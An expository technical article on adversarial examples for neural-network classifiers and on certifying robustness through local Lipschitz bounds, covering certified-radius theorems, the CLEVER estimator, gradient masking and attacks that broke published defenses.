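# Can the Local Smoothness of a Classifier Be Guaranteed Against Adversarial Attacks?

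## Local smoothness, and why a trained classifier does not come with it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example photographs into kinds of animal. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input, often invisible to people, that makes the classifier pick a wrong class. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way are vulnerable to such attacks. A common remedy, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked inputs. This helps, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that it comes with no guarantee, and that engineers can only measure its effect against attacks they already know.

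A classifier is locally smooth around an input if small changes to the input change its outputs only a little. A proof that the classifier is smooth enough around a photograph guarantees that no attack on that photograph up to some size will succeed, even one that nobody has invented yet.

### Scores, margins and slopes

A classifier uses a score function to assign each class a number, and picks the class with the highest score. The margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest.

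An image is a list of pixel values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per value. Research in this field often uses two measures of distance in that space. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. For example, MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits, stored as 784-pixel images with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If every pixel in one of these images is brightened by 0.1, the image moves an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 times the square root of 784, which is 2.8. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x contains every input within distance ε of x, under whichever distance is being used.

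The Lipschitz constant of a score function F is the smallest number L for which ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the steepest slope of F between any two inputs. The constant is called global when the pairs range over the whole input space and local when they are restricted to one perturbation ball.

A toy classifier illustrates the difference between local and global constants. Its input is a number between 0 and 10, the score of class A is x², and the score of class B is always 4. At x = 3 the scores are 9 and 4, so the classifier picks A with a margin of 5. The slope of x² rises to 20 over the whole range, so the global constant is 20, but between 2.7 and 3.3 the slope never exceeds 6.6. An attacker who can move the input by 0.3 can therefore lower A's score by at most 6.6 × 0.3, about 2, and A stays ahead. Someone who knew only the global constant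 would have to allow for a drop of 6, which would put A behind B, so they could not guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

### Flat, constant, correct

Near an input x, a classifier's scores may change little, its decision may stay constant, and that decision may be correct. People often use "robust" for all three without distinguishing them.

The classifier's decision is constant inside a ball around an input if every class score changes by less than half the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores at that input. The highest score then falls by less than half the margin and every other score rises by less than half, so the top class stays the same. A theorem uses this fact to give a radius within which the decision does not change.

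A classifier's decision can stay constant even where its scores change steeply. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the slopes a thousand times steeper but leaves every decision unchanged. The margins grow by the same factor, so a large margin alone does not show that a decision is stable. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard image network, ResNet-56, around one small photograph. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. On the same photograph, a network built to have a slope of at most 1 provably keeps its decision out to a distance of about 0.24.

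Smoothness does not make a classifier correct. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has perfectly flat scores and a constant decision, but it is wrong about every input from any other class, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes text classifiers that nearly collapsed into constant ones during training meant to make them provably robust. One of them classified 51.9% of documents correctly, and the share with a proof of stability against synonym swaps stayed close to that figure. Even a useful classifier can be confidently wrong at x, in which case a proof of stability shows only that it stays confidently wrong nearby.

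A classifier can also be correct everywhere without being constant around each input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) separates two definitions of robustness. Under "constant in the ball", the classifier must give every input near x the true class of x. Under "exact in the ball", it must give each nearby input its own true class. The paper's clearest example is parity, which is whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping one of those bits changes the true answer, so a perfect parity classifier fails the constant-in-the-ball test at every input.

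Most of the field uses the constant version because checking the exact version requires true labels for the perturbed inputs, which *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes usually do not exist. The substitution is harmless as long as the true class does not change inside the ball. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives the standard case, in which the perturbed images still look the same to people and the classifier was right about the originals. A prediction on a perturbed image is then wrong exactly when it differs from the original prediction.

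The substitution fails badly when the ball is too big. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took an MNIST classifier that provably classifies 87% of test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. One of them then edited 50 digits by hand, changing each pixel by at most 0.4, so that they read as different digits. Human judges gave 88% of them a new label. The classifier mostly gave its original answers, and its output matched the judges' labels on 12% of the 50. The proof was correct, but a change within its radius could turn a 3 into a 5.

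### The assumption that failed

An imperceptible change to an image does not normally change what it shows, and for years researchers assumed that it would not change a network's answer either. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) stated this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* before testing it. They thought it natural to expect that, within a small enough radius of a training image, the network would give high probability to the correct class.

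For an image x and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change r, measured in ℓ2, that made the network assign x + r to that class while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a standard optimizer to reduce a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong class, and adjusted the weight until the network chose the wrong class. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, from small MNIST classifiers to AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet photograph-recognition contest in 2012.

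On MNIST, small changes chosen by the search caused more errors than much larger random noise. The researchers measured each change by its root-mean-square size per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (an ℓ2 length of about 28) made the digits barely readable but left accuracy at 51%. Chosen changes of about 0.06 (an ℓ2 length of about 1.7) left accuracy at 0%. A second comparison tested both kinds of change on the same network, which had two hidden layers of 200 units. Noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images, while chosen changes averaging 0.065 caused errors on all of them.

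Networks trained on different data shared some of these weak spots. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then altered test images so that one network misclassified them, and enlarged the alterations to a size of 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of the altered images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

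Geometry explains most of why random noise affects a classifier less than an adversarial attack of the same size. Over a short distance, the lead of one class over another is approximately linear, so a change r alters it by the inner product w·r, where w is the slope vector. When r points along w, the effect is the product of their lengths. A random r in n dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, and its typical effect is smaller by a factor of about √n. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and almost 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Averaging over random directions therefore understates the worst slope by about that factor, which makes a steep function look flat. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared robustness to random noise with robustness to adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers.

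Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the probability that a random perturbation crosses the decision boundary. If the boundary is a flat plane at distance ε from the input, a random point from a ball of radius δ around the input lands on the far side with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For 784 pixels and a radius twice the distance to the boundary, this bound is about 5 in 10⁵⁰.

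Random noise changes the answers of real networks more often than the flat model predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, which has images of the same size, the formula with δ = 5ε gives a chance of about 6 in 100 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should almost never succeed. But Sutton and colleagues found a flip for about 13% of the attackable test images. Either real boundaries curve towards the input or they lie closer than the attack had found. Noise still missed most of the weak points, and it missed nearly all of them on the large photographs of ImageNet. Sutton and colleagues could attack 94.2% of the ImageNet validation images on ResNet50, a widely used network. At least one of 2,000 random changes, up to ten times the length of the successful attack, altered the answer for only 2.5% of those images.

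Ordinary training can leave the weak directions in place because it rewards correct answers on the data, and the data may not constrain the classifier between and beside the examples. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives an example in which all the data lie on a single line through a high-dimensional space, with one class on each side of the origin. A linear classifier whose boundary is almost parallel to that line classifies every example correctly, but a tiny step off the line can move any example across the boundary. Testing would not detect the problem, because the test examples come from the same line.

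### Multiplying the layers

Szegedy and colleagues also gave a first method for bounding the slope. A network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, together they stretch them by at most L₁ × L₂, and so on down the chain. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the largest stretch is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm. The usual step between such layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. So the product of the spectral norms bounds the global Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, states the same bound for feedforward networks in general.

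For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed these upper bounds; the running product is added here.

| Layer | Upper bound on stretch | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

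The total is about 790,000, though no single layer's stretch factor looks alarming, and this excludes AlexNet's normalization layers, which have stretch factors of their own. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one value by a single brightness step out of 255 moves the input by about 0.004. The bound allows the scores to shift by about 3,100 in response, which is too large to guarantee anything useful about AlexNet's behaviour.

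Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. The bound must be small relative to the margin, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 shrinks the bound without changing any decision.

The bound can be large even when the true Lipschitz constant is small, because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most always lined up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but multiplying the two layers' constants gives 100. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) collects published measurements of this gap in networks with unconstrained weights, ranging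 from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

Global bounds are no easier to keep small in newer architectures. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy at predicting internet text. Matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. Networks designed around the multiplication rule keep each factor near 1. For other networks, a local constant is a more promising target because, as Petersen and Zech note, a network may be far less steep around a given input than its global bound suggests.

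### Which neighbourhoods count, and how to count them

No useful classifier can be stable around every input. If it can give two different answers, a boundary separates them, and a tiny change to an input right beside that boundary can flip the answer. Stability matters within balls around the inputs the system will receive, at sizes an attacker can use. A guarantee for a radius far below one brightness step offers no protection for ordinary image files, which cannot store so small a change. A radius of 0.4 on MNIST is large enough to redraw the digit. The norm and radius are part of the threat model, the stated set of changes that an attacker is assumed to be able to make.

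Once a threat model is fixed, the quantity to measure is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and on which its decision stays constant throughout the ball. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a large network, so researchers bound it from below and above. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius, within which the decision is proved constant, is at least the stated size. The upper bound is attacked accuracy, the share it still gets right after the best known attacks. These bounds hold when both are measured on the same test inputs and the proof method is sound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both, using AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, to measure attacked accuracy.

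Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both depend on the tools used to measure them as well as on the classifier. A loose proof method fails to certify some inputs that are in fact robust, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) adds that a model trained with one method's bounds in mind can score worse when a different method checks it. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist, so it makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The gap between the two figures can be large. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, an ordinarily trained text classifier based on the Mamba architecture has a certified accuracy of 0% against synonym substitution, but an accuracy of about 50% under attack. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere in that range, which a tighter proof or a stronger attack could narrow.

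## How a bound on local slope becomes a certified radius

A certified radius follows from how far the winning class is ahead at an input and how quickly that lead can shrink as the input moves. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the slope of whole networks in 2013. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved the first theorem that turns a slope bound into a radius for an individual input.

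### The theorem and its proof

Let F_j(x) be the score of class j at input x, and let c be the class that the classifier picks there. The lead of c over a rival class j is F_c(x) − F_j(x), and the margin is the smallest of these leads. The gradient ∇F_j(y) lists the slopes of the score at a point y, one for each input coordinate. B(x, R) is the perturbation ball of radius R around x. For scores with continuous gradients, the theorem defines

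α = max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of [F_c(x) − F_j(x)] / S_j(R) },

where S_j(R) = max over y in B(x, R) of ‖∇F_c(y) − ∇F_j(y)‖_q.

The classifier then predicts c at x + δ for every change δ with ‖δ‖_p < α. When ‖δ‖_p = α, another class may tie with c.

For a ball of radius R around the input, the formula divides each lead at the input by that lead's steepest slope anywhere in the ball. The certified radius is the smallest of these quotients or R, whichever is smaller. The calculation can be repeated for other values of R to find the largest certified radius.

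The formula measures the attacker's change in the ℓp norm and the slope in its dual, the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual norm of a slope vector w is the most that a linear function with slopes w can change over a step of length 1. If w = (3, −4), the best ℓ2 step of length 0.1 points along w, which has ℓ2 length 5, so the function changes by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.1 can take the step (0.1, −0.1), which changes the function by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. The slope is measured in the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks, because ℓ2 is its own dual, and in the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks, which is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

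Let g = F_c − F_j be the lead over a rival class j, and let δ be a change no longer than R. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the lead changes by the integral of ∇g(x + tδ)·δ as t runs from 0 to 1. By Hölder's inequality, the general form of the dual-norm rule, the integrand is at most ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖_q × ‖δ‖_p in absolute value. Every point on the line lies in the ball, so the gradient norm never exceeds S_j(R), and the lead falls by at most S_j(R) × ‖δ‖_p. Class j can catch up within the ball only if the lead falls by all of g(x), which requires a change of length at least g(x)/S_j(R). This holds for every rival and every R, so we can take the smallest quotient over the rivals and then choose the R that gives the largest certified radius.

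The slope is in the denominator, so replacing its exact value with an upper bound shrinks the radius but keeps the guarantee valid. An underestimate of the slope would inflate the radius and could certify changes that flip the decision. In practice, an upper bound is usually the only option because computing the exact local slope is NP-complete, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes, and nobody knows an efficient general method. For deep networks, most of the work goes into finding an upper bound tight enough to be useful.

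A certified radius does not require continuous gradients, which many networks lack. The common ReLU step, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) derives a radius for two-class ReLU networks directly from the definition of the local Lipschitz constant. The radius is the lead divided by that constant. Petersen and Zech restate the theorem without gradients, replacing the steepest gradient with the largest ratio |g(y) − g(x)| / ‖y − x‖ over the points y in the ball.

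### Choosing the size of the ball

A slope bound for a ball is valid only inside that ball, so the formula caps the radius at R. A larger ball raises this cap but may contain steeper places, so the quotient falls or stays the same. Suppose the classifier has two classes, the lead is 3, and the slope bounds are as follows.

| Ball radius R | Bound on the slope of the lead | Lead ÷ slope | Certified radius |
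|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | 60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The smallest ball guarantees the lead only for changes up to 0.2, because its slope bound of 10 applies only that far. If the bound held farther out, the lead would last up to 0.3, but without it the lead might vanish just beyond 0.2. In the ball of radius 0.4, the slope bound is so high that the lead could vanish at 0.2. The best radius, 0.25, occurs where R and the quotient are equal. Hein and Andriushchenko find this point by binary search. With a global slope bound, no search is needed because the same bound applies to every ball.

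Even the best R can fall well short of the true distance to the decision boundary. In the toy classifier of the previous section, class A scores x² and class B always scores 4. At x = 3, A leads by 5, and the steepest slope within distance R is 2(3 + R). R equals the lead divided by this slope at about 0.68, but the decision boundary is at x = 2, a distance of 1. The theorem gives a smaller radius because it uses the slope at x = 3.68, the steepest in the ball. A's lead grows in that direction, and the boundary is in the other. Petersen and Zech's version gives 0.74 because it uses only the average slope between x and each other point. The global slope of 20 gives 0.25.

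For a linear classifier, the theorem is exact. If F_j(x) = w_j·x, the gradient of the lead is w_c − w_j everywhere, so the size of the ball does not matter and

α = min over j ≠ c of (w_c − w_j)·x / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

A step of exactly this length in the worst direction makes a rival class's score equal to the leading class's. With a lead of 2 and a slope vector of (3, −4), the radius is 2/5 = 0.4 in ℓ2 and 2/7, about 0.29, in ℓ∞. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that certification by local Lipschitz constants is incomplete for ReLU networks, meaning it can fail to certify points that are robust, even though these networks are linear within each of many small regions.

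### One slope for two scores

The theorem bounds the slope of the difference between two scores. A simpler approach is to bound each score's slope separately and add the two bounds. This is also valid, because ‖∇F_c − ∇F_j‖ is never larger than ‖∇F_c‖ + ‖∇F_j‖, but the resulting bound can be much looser because two scores often rise and fall together. If brightening a photograph raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" equally, both scores are steep in that direction, but the difference between them does not change.

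Suppose an input has two coordinates, u and v, and two classes have scores 10u + v and 10u − v. Each score has an ℓ2 slope of about 10.05, so adding the separate bounds gives 20.1 for the slope of the lead, the first score minus the second. The lead is 2v, so its slope is only 2. Where the lead is 1, the separate bounds certify a radius of about 0.05, while the bound on the lead itself certifies 0.5, the true distance to the decision boundary.

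Many methods produce neither kind of bound. They give one ℓ2 constant L for the whole list of scores, treated as a single vector. For this case Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that the decision cannot change within

radius = margin / (√2 L).

The factor √2 comes from a limit on how much two scores can change at once. An input change of length ε moves the score vector by at most Lε. If the top score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (Lε)², and the lead shrinks by a + b. This sum is largest when a and b both equal Lε/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 Lε. A factor of 2 would be too cautious because the two scores cannot both change by Lε.

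The factor depends on the norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* uses Hölder's inequality to show that it is 2^(1 − 1/p) when the same ℓp norm measures both the input and the scores. This gives 2 for ℓ∞, since every score can change by the full amount at once, and 1 for ℓ1, since the bound limits the sum of the absolute changes across all scores.

In the example with u and v, L is about 14.1 and √2 L is 20, which is hardly better than adding the separate slopes. A single constant for the whole score vector does not capture that the two scores move together. Tsuzuku and colleagues recover part of this information with a second formula, which multiplies a constant for the network up to its last layer by ‖w_c − w_j‖, the distance between the two classes' weights in that layer. They used this version in their experiments. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved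 Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) compares the three options (adding the separate slopes, √2 L, and bounding the difference directly) and reports that the direct bound works best.

### How much a local bound gains

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global constant is a poor measure of an ideal robust classifier. The scores of such a classifier would barely change within large regions and would change sharply between them. The sharp transitions alone would determine the global constant, which would also apply to inputs far from them.

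They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, using a smooth approximation of ReLU so that the theorem applied. The datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They bounded the local slope by limiting how strongly each hidden unit can respond anywhere in the ball, and the global slope by multiplying the spectral norm of the first layer by ‖w_c − w_j‖. They then computed both ℓ2 radii for the test images and averaged the ratio of the global radius to the local one.

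| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay (penalizing large weights) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz (penalizing steep leads) | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global radius was smaller in every case. At the lowest ratio, 0.13, the local bound gave a radius almost eight times as large. On MNIST without regularization, it was only about 1.4 times as large. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global bounds would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks, since they were already this loose with one hidden layer.

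That conclusion needs qualifying because the experiment compares two computed bounds, and a computed global bound can lie far above the true global slope. Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to measure separately how much was lost to a loose computed bound and how much to using the global slope instead of the local one. In an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the median radius they could certify was 0.012, while the median change found by an attack was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They estimated that their computed bound was 40 times the true global slope, and that the true global slope was only 1.13 times the local slope. The radius based on the local slope was still smaller than the attack's change by a factor of 1.8. These factors are approximate because the team estimated the true slopes by searching for large gradients, and such a search can miss the largest. Still, the estimates suggest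 that most of the loss in this network came from multiplying the layers' constants together, and that even a perfect local slope would have certified a radius smaller than the attack's change.

A local bound can also be loose. Hein and Andriushchenko certified kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. With standard regularization on MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.058, while their attack needed an average change of 1.91 to alter the classification. Their training method raised that average change to 3.12 but lowered the average certified radius to 0.045. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the small radii to their slope bound, which takes the worst case for every pair of training examples separately.

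### Penalizing steep leads during training

The theorem gives a large radius when the leads are large and their slopes are small. Ordinary training already pushes the leads up. Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty on the slopes, which they call cross-Lipschitz regularization:

Ω = (1 / nK²) × the sum over training points x_i and pairs of classes l, m of ‖∇F_l(x_i) − ∇F_m(x_i)‖₂².

Here n is the number of training points and K is the number of classes. The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same function to every score does not change the penalty. The usual classification loss has the same property. A penalty on each score's own slope would also penalize changes shared by all the scores, which cannot change the decision.

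The penalty Ω acts only at the training points, but the theorem requires a bound on the slope throughout the ball around the input being certified. A lead can be flat at a training image and steep a short distance away, so a low value of Ω does not certify any input, even a training image.

On MNIST, the penalty enlarged the certified radii, with similar or lower test error. For one image of a 1, the attack needed a change of 2.6 to flip the prediction of the network trained with the penalty, against 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. The change of 2.6 produced a digit that lay between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10, the certified radii were not significantly better than with the other methods. On a dataset of German traffic signs, they were slightly better than with dropout, but the network trained with dropout was much more accurate.

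Hein and Andriushchenko also trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the penalty. Their attack then needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but accuracy was slightly lower and training was ten times slower. They could not certify any radius for this network because their slope bound covered only networks with one hidden layer.

### A large margin with a small radius

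A large margin doesn't guarantee a large certified radius if the slope is steep. In the ResNet-56 example from Brau and colleagues, a margin of 10.2 vanished within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so it fell by about 146 per unit of distance on average. Any valid bound on the margin's slope must be at least this high, so no correct calculation could certify a radius above about 0.07.

The comparison network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its slope is at most 1 by design, and it had a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula with L = 1, that radius corresponds to a margin of 0.34. The ResNet's margin is 30 times larger, but its decision flips at less than a third of the comparison network's certified radius.

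A 1-Lipschitz design makes it possible to calculate a certified radius, but Brau and colleagues point out that such a network can still have tiny margins and therefore useless certificates. Its training must also enlarge the margins. The ResNet has a large margin, 10.2, but its scores are not 1-Lipschitz. If we assumed they were, we would calculate a radius of 10.2/√2, or about 7.2, which is a hundred times the distance at which its answer changes.

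## Estimating local smoothness by sampling and by attack

For a large network, estimating the slope is easier than computing an upper bound on it. An engineer can measure the slope at many points, or run an attack and record how far it had to move the input to change the prediction. Both methods can miss the worst case, which makes the classifier look safer than it is by an unknown amount. Sound bounds, the subject of the next section, avoid this error but take more computation.

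### Three slopes for one network

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, estimated the slope of a trained AlexNet in three ways. They measured the output of its last convolutional layer rather than the class scores, and used pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Method | Slope |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the layers' largest stretches | 2,510 |
| Steepest local slope at any of 500 photographs | 1.44 |
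| Largest ratio of output change to input change, over a million random pairs of photographs | 0.00732 |

To find the local slope at a photograph, Zou and colleagues deleted the units that the photograph left inactive and computed the largest singular value of what remained. The true constant could lie anywhere between 1.44 and 2,510, since only 2,510 is an upper bound. They believe that 1.44 is nearly right, because 50 photographs of a single fish species gave the same range of slopes as all 500. This evidence is weak, since an attacker is not limited to unaltered photographs. Images of pure noise gave much smaller slopes, so the choice of inputs also affects the estimate.

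The ratio of feature change to distance between pairs of photographs is about 200 times smaller than the steepest local slope, because photographs lie far apart and the steep stretch around each is very short. Zou and colleagues moved away from a photograph in its steepest direction and divided the change in the features by the distance travelled. The result came close to the local slope only for tiny steps. They mention 10⁻⁵ as a distance far below the gap between two photographs. For comparison, changing one pixel value by one brightness step moves the image by 1.

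A region of input space too small to contain any image file still counts towards the local Lipschitz constant, and can shrink the certified radius for no practical gain. But the slope at a photograph does help an attacker. When Zou and colleagues kept moving in the steepest direction, AlexNet changed its answer on 50 test photographs at distances of around 1,000, which is only about 2.5 brightness steps per pixel value. It reclassified one king snake as a loggerhead turtle. Most random directions were less effective at the same distance, even though the quotient for the steepest direction was by then far below the local slope.

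### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates a radius from sampled slopes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for networks too large for the proof methods of the time. The calculation for an input x, its predicted class c and a rival class j runs as follows.

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius 5 around x.
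2. At each point, compute the gradient of the lead F_c − F_j and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end point, which becomes the estimate of the steepest slope in the ball.
6. Divide the lead at x by that estimate. The score is the quotient or 5, whichever is smaller.

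The user repeats the procedure for each rival class and takes the smallest score. A batch took 2.9 to 8.9 seconds on one graphics card for three ImageNet networks, so all 500 batches took up to 75 minutes per rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

The fifth step relies on a theorem from extreme-value statistics. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because the slopes of a Lipschitz function have a finite upper bound. Fitting this distribution lets CLEVER estimate a maximum slope steeper than any in the sample.

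The extrapolation can still underestimate the maximum slope. Weng and colleagues found that the sampled maxima passed a goodness-of-fit test for the reverse Weibull distribution on at least 93% of the images for every network. But the test only compares the curve with the sampled maxima, and the curve's end point lies beyond them. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, so the chance of sampling a slope equals the share of the ball occupied by regions with that slope. If the steepest region fills a billionth of the ball, there is a 99.95% chance that 512,000 samples will all miss it, and the other slopes give no information about it.

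High dimensions also make it hard to sample points close to the image. In an ℓ2 ball with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.02% of the radius. In a ball of radius 5, nearly every random point is therefore almost exactly 5 away from the image. The attacks that Weng and colleagues ran on their CIFAR-10 networks needed average changes of between 0.15 and 2.1, so almost no samples fell in the region where the attacks took place.

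Weng and colleagues' own results show that the score is not a lower bound on the attack distance. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score was larger than the length of a successful attack for up to 25% of the images, although Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of the images.

A more worrying comparison comes from MNIST, where Weng and colleagues tested a network with and without bounded ReLU, a defense that caps the output of each unit. Each attack targeted the class that the network considered least likely. The defense raised the average score from 1.26 to 3.31, which they took as a sign that it made the network more resilient, but the average attack distance hardly changed, from 2.38 to 2.35. A unit at its cap has a slope of zero, which may be why the sampled slopes fell.

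CLEVER improved on an older method that computes slopes between pairs of sampled points. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with the same choice of target class, the older method gave a radius of 2.63, CLEVER gave 0.16, and the attack needed a perturbation of 0.84. Researchers still use extreme-value estimates, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists among the ways to estimate a network's slope.

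### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, built a case in which CLEVER fails completely. He placed a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network to round every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. Ordinary image files already use these levels, so the network's outputs on them don't change and it remains just as vulnerable. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, where a random point almost never lands, so all the sampled gradients are zero. CLEVER then computes its score as if the network were constant, which gives the maximum score.

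This is gradient masking, in which the gradients near an input carry no useful information, so the network looks flat or hard to attack when it is not. A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER was only meant for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function is then Lipschitz, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one as small as desired.

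For this to work on an image, the ramps must fill well under a billionth of each step, because 3,072 pixel values and 512,000 samples give about 1.6 billion chances to land on one. At the usual 32-bit precision, such a ramp is indistinguishable from a jump. This fits Goodfellow's other point, that rounding on a digital computer turns every function into a constant or a staircase. A unit pushed far into its flat range can have a gradient that rounds to exactly zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and a user with a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement has failed.

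Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intend CLEVER for engineers who know how their network processes its input. Such an engineer can see the staircase and compute gradients as if it passed its input through unchanged. The paper adds that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids the flat ends of the final probability function, and that its random points are likely to fall outside any small masked area around the input.

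They tested the reply on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input steps that block gradients: cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. With the substitute gradients, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the plain network, so the masking did not inflate them.

The experiment shows that CLEVER can handle a masking step that the user knows about and can replace. It does not help with unnoticed masking, such as a rounding error or a network that has learned misleading gradients. The substitute gradient also belongs to a slightly different function from the one in use. Weng and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they wrote that their technique could safely eliminate the concern. Goodfellow's central claim stands, and the Inception-v3 results, which involve no staircase, support it.

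### Defenses that fell to adapted attacks

Gradient masking misleads attacks as well as slope estimates, because most strong attacks follow the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Experiments, but no proofs, suggested that each defense could resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's threat model.

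Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to how each defense spoiled the gradient. Some defenses processed the image with an operation that had no usable gradient, much like Goodfellow's staircase. For these, Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation when computing the network's answer and used a smooth stand-in only when computing gradients, the technique that Weng and colleagues later borrowed. When a defense altered the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defenses ran the input through a long internal loop, which made gradients vanish or explode, so the attack searched over different variables that avoided the loop.

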